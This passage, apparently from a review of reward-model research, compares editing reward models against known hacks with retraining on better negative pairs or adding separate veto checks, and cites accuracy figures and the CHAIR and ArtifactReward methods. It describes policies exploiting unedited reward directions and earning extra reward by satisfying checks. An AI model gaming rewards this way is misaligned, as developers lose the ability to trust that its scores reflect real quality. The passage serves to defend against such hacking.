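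Liu, Bo and colleagues report that editing raised accuracy on the targeted hacks by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 points more than the better fine-tuning method did. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test, the gain was 2.4 points. Their results for individual models imply larger averages of 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3 points, respectively.

One group of pairs resembles the problem of altered prompts, because the hacked response answers a related but different prompt. The edits did not target these pairs, yet average accuracy on them rose from 66.8% to 72.5%. Most of the gain came from three models, and two others got slightly worse. These accuracies only measure choices between fixed responses, and a policy trained on the reward could learn to exploit directions that the edits did not change.

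### Better negatives or separate checks

Li and colleagues' retraining is a good reason to improve the negatives. They changed only the training pairs, keeping the features, the scoring layer and the loss, and a reward that had selected captions no better than chance became useful. A single score also takes far less compute than answering 20 questions. Vetoes cover only the hacks that someone has already described, whereas pairs from the policy's own outputs can include errors that nobody has named. Developers could collect new pairs as the policy changes, although Li and colleagues tried only one round.

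The argument for separate checks is that comparing real and altered prompts misses flaws in the image itself. For example, a picture of two dogs with five legs each matches "two dogs" and contradicts "three dogs", so choosing the right prompt does not penalise the extra legs. More altered prompts would not help, because qualities that depend only on the image cancel out whenever two prompts are compared for the same image. ArtifactReward addressed this kind of flaw with only about 200 example images. Using a veto as the check also prevents the policy from earning extra reward by satisfying it.

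Developers can combine the two approaches, as Li and colleagues did when they used CHAIR and an object detector to label a generator's errors. But the reward then inherits the check's blind spots. If CHAIR misses an invented object, the retrained head is not trained to penalise it, and a CHAIR score will not reveal the mistake.
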